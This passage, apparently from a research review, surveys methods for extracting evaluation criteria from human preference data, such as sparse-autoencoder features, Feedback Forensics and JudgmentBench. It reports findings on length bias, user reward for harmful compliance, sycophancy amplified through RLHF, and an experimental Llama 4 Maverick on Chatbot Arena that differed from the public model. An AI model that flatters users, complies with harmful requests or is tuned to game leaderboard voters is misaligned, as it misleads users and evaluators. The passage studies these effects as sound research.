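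On average, 19.6 of the 32 features pass this test. When the team replaced the autoencoder with principal component analysis, a standard way to summarise data in fewer numbers, only 4.9 passed. The threshold is low, however, since a correlation of about 0.18 is enough with 300 pairs. The average correlation across all 32 features is 0.33. The descriptions are therefore rough guides, and Movva and colleagues recommend looking at actual pairs before relying on a description.

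The third step brings in the labels. For each feature, the team fits a logistic regression:

Pr(A preferred) = σ(α + β · z + γ · ℓ)

Here z is the feature's activation and ℓ is the difference in word count between the two responses. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. The team scales z and ℓ so that one unit is one standard deviation. The coefficient β then measures the feature's effect on the label, while γ accounts for the effect of length. With a β of 0.4, one extra unit of z multiplies the odds of A winning by about 1.5, which raises an even chance to 60%.

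Without the length term, features that merely accompany long answers would look important wherever annotators prefer long answers.

The team reports each effect as a change in win rate: response A's predicted chance of winning when A has more of the feature, minus its chance when response B has more. Because the program shuffles the order of the responses, this is roughly 2 × criterion accuracy − 1, apart from the correction for length. A change of +20% means the response with more of the feature wins about 60% of the time, and −20% means it wins about 40%. The share of pairs in which a feature is active corresponds to coverage.

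### How much of the choice the features explain

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets and concentrated on five. These were PRISM, Community Alignment, LMArena (the later name of Chatbot Arena), HH-RLHF (Anthropic's 2022 collection of choices about helpfulness and harmlessness), and pairs of Reddit comments, where the comment with at least twice as many upvotes as the other counts as preferred.

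What's In My Human Feedback uses AUC to measure how well its features predict which response wins. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random pair that A won than to a random pair that B won, so guessing gives 0.5. The features averaged 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model fine-tuned on the same data.

| Dataset | 32 features | Full embeddings | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
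| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 |

The features achieve 93% of the reward model's improvement over guessing on LMArena but only 30% on HH-RLHF, so the features don't include most of what predicts a choice in HH-RLHF.

These scores also come from the autoencoder's feature values, not from the written descriptions. Movva and colleagues did not test how accurately an LLM judge predicts preferences when given the descriptions as a rubric. Such a judge would probably do worse, because the descriptions match their features only loosely.

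As a second check, the team used explanations that some Community Alignment annotators wrote for their choices. For 5,000 pairs, GPT-5 judged whether the explanation mentioned any of the four features active in that pair. It found a match for 60.4% of the explanations, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features. This shows that the features cover things people notice, but it is weaker evidence about why they chose a response, because active features describe how the responses differ and an annotator comparing two responses is likely to mention those differences anyway. GPT-5 also counted a match when the annotator liked something that the feature's description said to avoid.

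Three machine-learning researchers from outside the team then rated the descriptions of 47 features that predicted labels. By majority, they found all 47 clear and 41 helpful for understanding what people prefer. They judged only the wording, so the ratings don't show whether the descriptions fit the data.

The team compared its method with Inverse Constitutional AI, using each method's ten strongest criteria on each of five datasets. When each method's criteria were tested in a separate regression for each dataset, 43 of the new method's 50 criteria were statistically significant predictors of the label, compared with 28 of 50 for Inverse Constitutional AI. When both methods' criteria were in the same regression, the counts fell to 34 and 21.

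This test penalises repetition, because a criterion that duplicates another doesn't improve the prediction. That puts Inverse Constitutional AI at a disadvantage, since Clifford and colleagues found that its ranking can fill a list with versions of one idea. The comparison may also have favoured the new method for a less meaningful reason. An LLM applied Inverse Constitutional AI's written criteria to the pairs, while the autoencoder's features seem to have kept their original activations, so no information was lost by putting them into words.

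The two methods also differ in how broad their criteria are. Inverse Constitutional AI produced broad ones, such as answering directly and with specifics. It missed LMArena visitors' preference for headings, bold text, and unsafe answers, and the dislike of sustainability on Community Alignment. Narrow findings like these help someone inspecting a dataset, but a broad criterion may be easier to reuse on a new task.

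### The same criterion with opposite signs

Each dataset has its own autoencoder, so the features can't be compared directly. To test criteria across datasets, Movva and colleagues picked 12 descriptions general enough to apply anywhere. For 10,000 pairs from each of the five datasets, GPT-5-mini then marked which response fitted each description better. Unlike the AUC scores, these results show how the criteria perform as written text.

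Several criteria helped responses in some datasets and hurt them in others. Flippant jokes helped on Reddit and LMArena but hurt in HH-RLHF. An informal, expressive tone was a strong advantage on LMArena, but in PRISM it hurt responses more than any other criterion. Reddit users preferred responses that took a critical stance and stressed harms, while Community Alignment's annotators preferred responses that didn't. Annotators generally favoured direct, relevant answers and structured formatting across the datasets.

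Developers often train on a mixture of such datasets. Movva and colleagues warn that conflicting preferences may cancel out or affect the model in unexpected ways.

The annotators' values may not be the reason, because the prompts and responses also differ between the datasets, as they do in Findeis and colleagues' comparison. A joke on Reddit comes from a person in a public thread, while a joke in HH-RLHF comes from a chatbot, sometimes in reply to a request for help.

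Many annotators in Community Alignment judged a large number of conversations, so the team could estimate how preferences differ between individuals. They let the coefficient β vary between annotators and estimated its mean and standard deviation. The most divisive feature was prose instead of bulleted lists. It also had the largest effect in the dataset, at −48%, but the model estimates that 18% of annotators prefer prose, so a rubric that asked for lists would follow the dataset's strongest preference and still be wrong for those annotators.

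Preferences can also differ between people and LLM judges. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) trained one autoencoder on pairs from Community Alignment, LMArena and PRISM, and compared human labels with verdicts by three recent models. All three models favoured responses that stressed concrete structures and measurable processes over flexibility and uncertainty, whereas people slightly disfavoured these responses or at least did not share the preference. Two of the three, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were also less favourable than people to responses that fulfilled harmful requests, by about six percentage points. People and models judged the same prompts and responses, so the differences must come from the judges.

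### Unwanted advice about sustainability

On Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34%, so such responses won only about a third of the time. Someone who turned this result directly into a criterion would tell a judge to mark down responses that discuss the environment.

Movva and colleagues doubted that the annotators were hostile to environmentalism, since 75% of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Reading the pairs suggested that annotators instead disliked responses that brought up sustainability when it had little to do with the question. One user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the losing response urged them to rent or buy second-hand. Another, a beginner, wanted to build a website, and the losing response opened with the environmental impact of being online.

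Other features in the dataset fit this explanation. Responses also tended to lose when they emphasised community ties, technology, money, luxury, wellbeing or the arts. The feature with the largest positive effect, at +36%, describes concrete suggestions that don't turn the question into an ethical or systemic critique. Annotators probably disliked having any theme imposed on their question. The instruction to write responses with "diverse values" probably explains why a model would bring renewable energy into advice for a beginner building a website.

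Attitudes to the environment may still have played some part. The team found that the size of the effect differed significantly between countries and between political groups. Irrelevance alone would not easily explain those differences.

A reward model trained on these pairs could learn to penalize any mention of sustainability, even in an answer to someone who wants to reduce their emissions. A criterion copied from the feature's description would have the same fault. The criterion "Doesn't add themes the user didn't raise" would fit many of the same pairs and should work better on new prompts, although the paper doesn't test such a rewrite.

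### Refusals on LMArena

The strongest preference on LMArena was against refusals, with an effect of −31%. In the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one model typically declined a sexual or violent request and the other complied, and users almost always chose the one that complied. A separate feature, for responses without sexual descriptions or roleplay, had an effect of −14%. That effect remained after the team removed every pair containing an explicit refusal, so explicit refusals alone don't explain it.

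Datasets with more emphasis on safety show the opposite preference. PKU-SafeRLHF, for example, collects preferences specifically for safety training.

| Dataset | A response that... | Change in win rate | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | refuses the user's request | −31% | 16% |
| HH-RLHF | engages with violent or illegal requests | −14% | 9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | fulfils a harmful request | −34% | 27% |

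The LMArena feature is less clear-cut than its description suggests. It is active in 16% of pairs, but an LLM found explicit refusals in only 8.8%, so in nearly half of the pairs where it is active, neither response openly refuses. Also, not every refusal is clearly right. One printed example is a request for a mock interview with a plane-crash survivor who has apparently eaten the other passengers, and some readers would consider a refusal overcautious.

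To see whether these pairs affect training, Movva and colleagues swapped the labels of the 1,000 with the largest values of the refusal feature, so that the refusal counted as preferred. They trained one reward model on the original LMArena data and others with increasing numbers of swapped labels, then tested them on RewardBench 2. On its safety questions, where random guessing would score 25%, accuracy rose from 8.9% with the original labels to 46.2% with all 1,000 swapped. Accuracy on the other questions, including maths and instruction-following, did not change significantly.

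This is the paper's best evidence that a feature can be useful to developers. The feature made it possible to find a small set of pairs that had a large effect on what the reward model learned. But the resulting model still chose wrongly on more than half of the safety questions, and the results don't show whether it also began to favour refusals of harmless requests.

The same 1,000 swaps changed LMArena's rankings. The site rates models on the Elo scale, where the gap between two ratings gives the expected share of wins. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points, enough to turn an even match into a 66% chance of winning, and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. Llama 4 Maverick fell five places, and 16 of the 30 models moved by at least 50 points. These models date from 2024 and 2025, but the result suggests that a high rank on such a site can partly reflect how readily a model complies with whatever visitors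 ask.

Whether to swap the labels depends on what they will be used for. The original labels record what visitors chose, while the swapped ones record what the researchers think visitors should have chosen. The swapped labels may be better for training a safe model, but criteria extracted from them would no longer describe the preferences of LMArena's visitors.

### Correct answers and missing prompts

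Text embeddings reflect what a response is about much better than whether it is true. Movva and colleagues therefore removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding questions. In the ten invented pairs, the method would probably never produce the criterion "more accurate", even if the annotator had checked the facts carefully. If accurate answers also tended to be more specific, the method might produce "more specific" instead.

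The autoencoder's input also excludes the prompt. Including it helped little on average, raising AUC from 0.717 to between 0.722 and 0.726 in tests with the full embeddings. One reason may be that a response often reveals what the user asked. The gain was larger on HH-RLHF, from 0.647 to 0.674, when the model could combine information from the prompt and the response.

A small average gain can hide cases in which the prompt is essential. With the sustainability feature, for example, the same sentence about renewable energy is irrelevant to one question and exactly what another user wanted. The method found this pattern, but a person had to read the prompts to understand it.

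*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by grouping prompts as well as responses. For each kind of prompt, the method looks for response features that the labels favour more than they do for other prompts. It can distinguish a dataset that rewards refusing dangerous requests from one that also rewards refusing ordinary requests for advice, whereas a single average for refusals would combine both kinds of refusal.

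### Correlation and cause

Like the tests of Inverse Constitutional AI, the regression shows only correlations, as Movva and colleagues acknowledge. Correlations may still be enough to predict what training will do. Bhalla and colleagues tested this with Dolci, an open preference dataset. They used sparse autoencoder features to predict how training on Dolci would change a language model's responses, then trained the model and checked the predictions. Predictions based on response features explained 90% of the variation in the actual changes. Predictions tied to particular kinds of prompt explained 58%, perhaps because many of the prompt groups made up only about 0.1% of the data. They also found signs that Dolci rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and the trained model did become less safe.

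A rubric meant to record what people value needs more than this, and one way to get it is to ask them. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) let people read and correct written statements of what a model had inferred from their choices. In experiments on moral dilemmas and films, each with about 450 participants, the corrections improved predictions of later choices. However, participants chose between short options, and people may find it harder to say what influenced them when they compare long chatbot answers.

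*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) also raises doubts about sparse autoencoders themselves. It compared trained autoencoders with versions that had part of the network fixed at random values, and the partly random versions scored almost as well on interpretability (0.87 compared with 0.90). A language model may therefore be able to describe a feature that the autoencoder did not discover in the data. The paper studied the internal activations of language models, so its result may not apply to a small autoencoder trained on differences between responses. Movva and colleagues did find similar features on HH-RLHF when they retrained with another random seed, and again with a different embedding model. But they compared their autoencoder only with simpler ways of summarising the embeddings, so comparing it with a partly random version remains an obvious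 test to run.

One possible reason the features have a lower AUC than reward models is that some of the information they miss may be hard to put into words. Wedgwood and colleagues found that when features predicted the choices of LLM judges better, fewer of them could be described. Features from an ordinary autoencoder reached an AUC of 0.61 to 0.66, and 18 of 32 had reliable descriptions. Features taken from a network trained to predict the judges' choices reached 0.81 to 0.84, but at most six of them could be described.

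In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much written criteria can capture of human preference. They combined four methods of finding criteria, including one based on sparse autoencoders, and compared the results with models trained directly on the texts. Criteria and simple programs together accounted for at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, maths, law and journalism, but for as little as 61% in fields such as creative writing and peer review. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 30% that Movva and colleagues' features achieve on HH-RLHF, but the difference is large enough to suggest that a method that also took the prompt into account could put into words much of what their list misses on that dataset.

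## Feedback Forensics and JudgmentBench: what annotators reward

*What's In My Human Feedback* learns new features for each dataset, which makes it hard to compare what different groups of people reward. The *Feedback Forensics* toolkit (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a fixed list of 40 traits, such as "is more verbose" and "is more polite", and measures how closely each trait matches the labels in any set of preference pairs. Researchers can therefore compare different datasets, or experts, non-experts and an LLM that labelled the same responses.

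### Kappa, coverage and strength

Each trait works as a criterion. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash in the main experiments, reads a pair and picks the response that shows the trait more, or decides that both or neither show it. A program then checks how often these picks match the human labels, using Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of pairs on which the judge's pick matches the label, excluding pairs where the judge picked neither or both, and p_e is the share that would match by chance. Complete agreement gives a kappa of 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0. A negative kappa means annotators tended to choose the response with less of the trait.

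The judge sees the responses in random order, so Findeis and colleagues set p_e to 0.5. Kappa then equals 2 × criterion accuracy − 1. They multiply it by coverage, which they call "relevance", to get the trait's strength:

strength = κ × coverage

For the ten invented pairs with factual questions, the figures are:

| Criterion | Coverage | Accuracy | Kappa | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "More accurate" | 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
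| "Longer" | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Strength ranks criteria exactly as Inverse Constitutional AI does, but on a scale from −1 to 1, so scores can be compared across datasets of different sizes.

Weighting by coverage keeps rare traits from dominating the list. On Chatbot Arena, "is more offensive" has a kappa of 0.74, the highest of all 40 traits, but it applies to only 70 of 10,000 pairs, so its strength is 0.005. But a low strength can mean either that annotators don't care about a trait or that the responses rarely differ in it.

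### What Chatbot Arena's visitors rewarded

Findeis and colleagues applied the list to 10,000 English conversations from Chatbot Arena, collected between June and August 2024. The accuracy figures below are calculated from their reported kappas.

| Trait | Coverage | Accuracy | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| More structured formatting | 71% | 62% | 0.17 |
| More verbose | 96% | 58% | 0.16 |
| More factually correct | 30% | 68% | 0.11 |
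| More confident statements | 43% | 62% | 0.10 |
| More concise | 47% | 40% | −0.09 |

The result for verbosity nearly matches the Inverse Constitutional AI study's result for "overly lengthy" responses on the same site. This supports the suspicion that the word "overly" made no difference in that study.

Factual correctness has the highest accuracy in the table but ranks below verbosity in strength because its coverage is low, just as "more accurate" ranks below "longer" in the ten invented pairs.

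The figure for correctness is also the least reliable. Two members of the team judged 101 of the pairs. Where they and Gemini all considered a trait relevant, Gemini agreed with them on which response showed it more 95% of the time for verbosity but only 64% of the time for factual correctness. The two people agreed with each other about correctness 90% of the time. Gemini also tended to call a response more correct when it was longer, better formatted or more confident. Findeis and colleagues think such links are often real but that Gemini may exaggerate them, so part of the 0.11 may reflect annotators rewarding responses for looking thorough.

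The results also depend on how a trait is worded. "More verbose" and "more concise" are opposites, yet Gemini applied the first to twice as many pairs as the second. Changing the judge can even reverse a result. When the team compared models' responses with GPT-4o's, Gemini 2.5 Flash rated Gemini 2.5 Pro as more polite (strength 0.47), while Claude Haiku 4.5 rated it as less polite (−0.22). But the two judges agreed on the direction of 95.5% of the effects that both found significant.

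### Experts, non-experts and GPT-4 on the same pairs

MultiPref, a dataset by Miranda and colleagues, lets researchers compare annotators on the same prompts and responses. Two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo labelled each of its roughly 10,000 response pairs. Findeis and colleagues sorted the human labels, which came from many people, into two expert sets and two non-expert sets.

| Strength of the trait | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4-Turbo |
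|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More formal language | 0.10, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.13 | 0.17 |
| More concise | −0.26, −0.27 | −0.31, −0.32 | −0.32 |

Since the judge's picks are the same for every group, the differences must come from the labels. When the judge picked one response as more verbose, experts chose that response about 66% of the time, non-experts 69% and GPT-4-Turbo 70%. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo may rely on simpler rules of thumb. The differences could also arise if experts' choices are less predictable in general, since random variation in labels would bring every strength closer to zero.

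For extracting criteria, the similarity between the groups matters more than the gap. Verbosity is the strongest of all 40 traits in the combined human labels, and no trait's strength differs by more than 0.08 across the five sets of labels. Paying for expert labels would make "longer" a slightly weaker criterion, but a method that ranks criteria by strength would still place it near the top.

Such criteria look slightly more accurate when the labels come from AI. A rubric extracted from GPT-4's labels, such as those in UltraFeedback, may therefore favour length and formatting more than people do. The preference for length varies between models. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of LLM judges, GPT-4o-mini favoured longer responses by 11.3 points more than people did, while Qwen2.5-7B favoured them by 1.9 points less.

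The choice of dataset mattered more than the choice of annotator. Verbosity had a strength of 0.34 in MultiPref, 0.26 in PRISM and 0.16 in Chatbot Arena. Annotators rewarded politeness in MultiPref and PRISM (0.14 and 0.15) but hardly at all in Chatbot Arena (0.01).

### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

The toolkit can also describe how two models differ. It replaces the human label with one that always selects one model's response, so strength measures how much more of a trait that model shows than the other.

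Findeis and colleagues used this to examine Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. When Meta released the model in April 2025, an experimental version was on Chatbot Arena, and users noticed that it behaved differently from the public one. The experimental version was no longer accessible, but the Arena team had published its responses. Findeis and colleagues gave the same prompts to the public version and compared the answers.

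The differences were close to the scale's maximum. The Arena version was more verbose (0.97), used more bold and italic text (0.96), sounded more enthusiastic (0.95) and engaged more actively with the user (0.95). A strength of 0.97 means that the Arena version gave the more verbose answer to at least 97% of the prompts. The Arena version's ranking was therefore a poor guide to the model people could download.

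The comparison doesn't establish that Meta tuned the Arena version to please voters. Voters had clearly rewarded only some of the traits that set that version apart. In the 2024 Arena data, verbosity and bold text had strengths of 0.16 and 0.08, while enthusiasm had 0.03 and active engagement 0.01.

### Lawyers and answers of known quality

Nobody has established which response in an Arena pair was really better, so Feedback Forensics can't determine whether people who chose longer responses chose well. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) deliberately created differences in quality by having Claude Opus 4.6 answer each of 30 legal tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause in a client's favour, at three levels: excellent, good and intermediate. Each prompt asked for the same level on six qualities, including analytical depth, precision and completeness.

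Fifty-one lawyers with a median of ten years' experience judged the answers. On some tasks, a lawyer scored one answer from each level, using a rubric legal experts had written for that task. On others, a lawyer compared three such answers in pairs, picking the better one in each pair.

| | Pairwise choices | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Higher level came out ahead | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
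| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The first row counts individual comparisons and treats a tied rubric score as half a success. For the second row, the team pooled all the lawyers' judgements on a task, ranked the three levels and compared that ranking with the intended one. Pooling explains how choices that are right only two thirds of the time can produce a nearly perfect ranking. If 17 lawyers vote independently and each is right 67% of the time, the majority is right more than nine times in ten.

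Pooling helps rubric scores much less if the criteria don't capture the intended differences, because every scorer then misses them too. When the team compared answers from different levels on single criteria, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties, so a typical criterion had a coverage of about a quarter. Among the rest, the higher-level answer did better only 53% to 57% of the time, an accuracy barely above guessing. Yang and colleagues don't conclude that rubrics are inferior in general, since other rubrics might have done better, and rubrics also show why an answer scored well.

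A lawyer's choice matched the majority of the other lawyers in 66.2% of cases. Two lawyers agreed only 55.3% of the time. Two people who independently favoured the higher level 67% of the time would agree on 56% of pairs, so the lawyers seem to have shared little beyond a modest preference for the higher level. However, they usually read different versions of the answers and might have agreed more about identical texts.

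### Making the weaker answer longer

The higher-level answer was also longer in 99.3% of the comparisons, and excellent answers were typically twice as long as intermediate ones. A criterion such as "longer" would therefore match the lawyers' choices about as often as "more thorough legal analysis", and the original pairs can't be used to distinguish the two. The lawyers can't have been choosing by length alone, though, because they would then have picked the higher-level answer almost every time.

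Yang and colleagues therefore asked 12 of the lawyers to judge some pairs again. They kept the excellent answer and generated a new version of the weaker one, which was longer than the excellent answer by as much as the old version had been shorter. If the excellent answer had 1,000 words and the intermediate one 500, the new intermediate answer would have about 1,500. Over 300 comparisons, the share of choices favouring the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

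To estimate the role of length, the team assumed that being longer had helped the excellent answer exactly as much as being shorter later hurt it:

before = 50% + Q + L

after = 50% + Q − L

L is the part of the advantage associated with length, and Q is the rest. Solving the equations gives 13.3 points for L and 7.0 for Q. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance. The 66% is a share of that advantage, not of the lawyers' choices, and its confidence interval is wide, from about 44% to 94%.

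At equal lengths, the model predicts that lawyers would choose the excellent answer 57% of the time. That is close to the 54.2% for rubric scores, so length may explain much of the apparent advantage of pairwise choices. Repeating the rubric scoring with the longer answers would have allowed a fair comparison, but the team didn't do this.

Yang and colleagues warn against calling the 66% a bias. The quality of a legal answer often depends on how well it covers exceptions and edge cases, which takes words. An "intermediate" answer of 1,500 words may also contain more useful analysis than one of 500, so the follow-up may have changed quality as well as length. The paper reports no control in which the team rewrote the weaker answer at its original length, so the effect of rewriting itself is unknown.

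### When is a regularity an artefact?

A lawyer comparing two memos might pick the longer one because it covers one more exception, which is a judgment of quality, or because it looks thorough on a skim, which is a shortcut. Both choices produce the same label, but only the shortcut produces an annotator artefact. Researchers have three main ways of telling such cases apart.

Researchers can control for length by including it in a regression, as Movva and colleagues did, or by comparing only responses of similar length, as Hu, Song and colleagues did in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024). Both methods can show that a criterion predicts choices beyond what length explains, but not that the length effect they remove was a bias. If good answers are long because they cover more, controlling for length removes some of the effect of quality too. It also requires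 enough pairs in which the better answer is shorter, and the original JudgmentBench comparisons contain almost none.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) gives an example of how a correlation with length can mislead. Six LLM judges scored answers with a rubric, and longer answers to the same question tended to get higher scores, with a median correlation of at least 0.60 for every judge. Yet when one model wrote answers 2.3 times as long as another's, the two models' average scores were nearly identical (0.868 and 0.875). Longer answers to the same question scored well because they met more of the criteria. Judges without a rubric may behave differently, but Hu and colleagues found something similar when GPT-4 chose between answers freely. GPT-4 preferred detailed answers to ordinary ones, but pasting an ordinary answer three times in a row lowered that answer's win rate.

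If annotators who know a subject better reward a trait less, the others may be using it as a shortcut. The MultiPref results fit this explanation but don't prove it, and comparing groups can't reveal a bias they all share. In JudgmentBench, lawyers with four to seven years' experience chose the higher-level answer 74% of the time, while those with at least 20 years chose it 56% of the time. The senior lawyers may have been less impressed by length, or they may have read less carefully or wanted something other than what the prompt called excellent. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds that prolonged strain may change what annotators reward, so groups could also differ because of their working conditions.

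Comparing groups is more informative when the judgement has a right answer. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, told models to respond either cautiously or authoritatively, then asked crowdworkers to mark errors. The researchers also carefully checked a sample of the responses. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors when a response was assertive. They also reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer there. A confident tone therefore distorted the crowdworkers' judgement of accuracy. The study also found a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and overall quality scores, but this is weaker evidence because, as the researchers point out, good responses may simply sound more assertive. The preference for confident statements on Chatbot Arena could likewise come from the tone itself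 or from better responses sounding more confident.

A dataset may contain few pairs in which two properties occur separately, like pairs 5 and 6 in the invented example, but researchers can create more by rewriting responses. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to exaggerate one feature of a response at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattering agreement or vagueness. It collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature and compared them with the choices of reward models.

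On average, the exaggerated features had a slight negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12) and a positive one with the reward models' choices (+0.36). In the data used to train those models, annotators had favoured both lists and jargon. In the rewritten pairs, people's preference for lists was stronger and their preference for jargon was weaker. This suggests that people like lists for their own sake, at least for the short questions in the study, but that annotators had chosen responses with jargon partly because of other features that came with it. Another explanation, from Bharadwaj and colleagues, is that people notice a feature more when it is the only difference between two responses.

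Rewriting also rarely changes just one thing. In the paper's example of added length, a short sentence on the benefits of exercise becomes a long one that also mentions jogging, 30 minutes a day and cortisol. The result shows how people react to this kind of padding, but not to the extra length of a fuller answer.

Some rewritten pairs can't show whether a judge rewards completeness or just length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared a complete answer with a shortened one, and an ordinary answer with one padded with filler. A judge that rewards either completeness or length will prefer the complete answer to the shortened one, so only the padded pair can distinguish the two. Three of the five LLM judges preferred the padded answer, while a Claude model tended to mark it down.

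### When agreeing with the user is right

Research on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, faced the same difficulty. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues reported that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of human choices in HH-RLHF, according to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026). This suggested that preference data teaches models to be sycophantic.

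*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) narrowed this conclusion by considering whether the user's claim was valid. In Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the biggest differences often came where agreement was appropriate. A criterion such as "agrees with the user" therefore fails to distinguish appropriate agreement from agreement with a mistaken claim. Adding a condition about whether the user is right fixes this. Similarly, "covers the relevant exceptions" is a better criterion for a legal memo than "longer".

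The narrower trait can still vary between datasets. In Feedback Forensics, "agrees with user even if factually incorrect" had a kappa of −0.36 on MultiPref and +0.29 on Chatbot Arena. It applied to at most 5% of the pairs, so its strength was close to zero in both. It could still do harm. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that a bias in comparison data can pass into the learned reward and grow in the trained model.

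Even when a test shows what annotators responded to, a developer has to decide whether it belongs in the rubric. People do seem to like lists, and a developer may reasonably reward them in a rubric for answers to practical questions. The same criterion would not suit a rubric for condolence letters, even though the labels were accurate.

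## A proposed set of 21 preference categories

Feedback Forensics starts from a ready-made list of 40 traits. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) instead derived a list of 21 categories, such as clarity and humour, from people's choices. They claim that these categories capture more than 89% of the variation in people's preferences, and they compare the list to the Big Five personality traits. If they are right, developers could write one short general rubric rather than extract a new one from every dataset.

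### From 18,319 choices to 21 categories

The data come from Chatbot Arena. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) describes 33,000 conversations that more than 13,000 people held with 20 models between April and June 2023. Vodrahalli and colleagues kept only English conversations that had a single question and answer and did not end in a tie, which left 18,319 pairs.

GPT-4o received each pair of responses along with the user's choice, and listed the most likely "stylistic" reasons for that choice. It stated each reason as a general phrase, such as "conciseness", and as one or more specific ones, such as "single-line lambda function" for a programming answer. It phrased each reason as something the user wanted more of. It also assigned topics to each conversation.

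This produced 4,469 different general phrases. GPT-4o then merged phrases with similar meanings, such as "brevity" and "concise", in random batches of fewer than 250, until 230 categories remained. The team kept those that appeared in at least 1% of the pairs, which left 21. A similar process reduced 3,012 topics to 21, coincidentally the same number.

| Category | Share of pairs | Examples of phrases in it |
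|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 48.2% | contextual and organizational clarity, situational awareness |
| Thoroughness | 39.2% | detail, compositional depth |
| Accuracy | 28.5% | precision |
| Concise | 15.3% | simplicity of language |
| Relevance | 15.1% | relevance to query |
| Engagement | 11.2% | enthusiasm, effective hook |
| Innovation | 5.2% | originality, creative reasoning |
| Organization | 2.9% | list structure |
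| Concentration | 1.7% | focus on social aspects |
| Environment | 1.3% | tone and emotion, tone and reassurance |

The other 11 are practicality, informativeness, diversity, comprehension, following instructions, customization, helpfulness, humour, context, direction and efficiency. Most pairs have two categories, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Clarity, thoroughness and accuracy make up about 60% of all category assignments.

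Some category names would mislead a judge. For example, "Environment" is about tone, so a developer would have to rename the category before using it in a rubric.

### What the 89% counts

The paper variously describes the 89% as a share of the variation between individuals, of the unique phrases and of the dataset. It can't be a share of the unique phrases because, according to the category sizes the paper lists, the 21 categories contain only 2,752 of the 4,469 phrases, or 62%. It is also unlikely to be a share of the variation between individuals, since the team didn't compare individuals' choices. It is probably the share of pairs for which at least one of GPT-4o's reasons falls into one of the categories.

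It therefore measures how well the categories summarise GPT-4o's explanations, not how well they predict choices. GPT-4o explained only why the winner won, so every reason automatically agrees with the label, and these reasons can't be used to calculate a criterion's accuracy. Unlike Inverse Constitutional AI, the method does not test each reason on pairs whose labels are hidden.

The list also contains thoroughness and conciseness. In the ten invented pairs, a model could attribute the eight wins by the longer response to thoroughness and the two wins by the shorter one to conciseness. The two categories would explain all ten choices after the fact, but they could not be used to predict any of them.

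In mathematics, a basis is a set of vectors that can be combined to produce every other vector in a space, and none of them can be built from the rest. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* comes closer to this meaning because its method finds preference directions at right angles to one another. The 21 categories lack this property, since clarity, organization and comprehension overlap.

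Overlap may be hard to avoid in descriptions of chatbot answers. Wojtowicz and colleagues used a model to name 15 dimensions of these answers, including conciseness, structure and clarity. On a scale where 1 means no overlap, the dimensions scored 0.54, compared with 0.84 to 0.90 for dimensions of films, wines and moral dilemmas. They also captured only 6% of the variation in the answers' embeddings, compared with 15% to 17% for the other three domains. But people may not care about most of the ways answers differ, so a short list could still capture most of what matters to them.

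The evidence for short lists in general is stronger than the evidence for these 21 categories. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, an early version of *What's In My Human Feedback?*, found that five to ten concepts accounted for much of the preference signal across six datasets. Xie and colleagues also found that Auto-Rubric soon produces few new criteria as it processes more pairs.

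### Asking raters why other people chose

To check GPT-4o's reasons, Vodrahalli and colleagues recruited 50 people online and gave each of them 20 tasks. In each task, a rater read a question and two Chatbot Arena responses, with the preferred response marked, and ticked every reason that seemed to explain the preference. The options appeared in random order:

| Option | Source of the phrase |
|---|---|
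| 1 | GPT-4o's reason for this pair |
| 2 | any pair with the same category and topic |
| 3 | any pair with the same topic |
| 4 | any pair with the same category |
| 5 | any pair in the dataset |
| 6 | "other reason(s)" |

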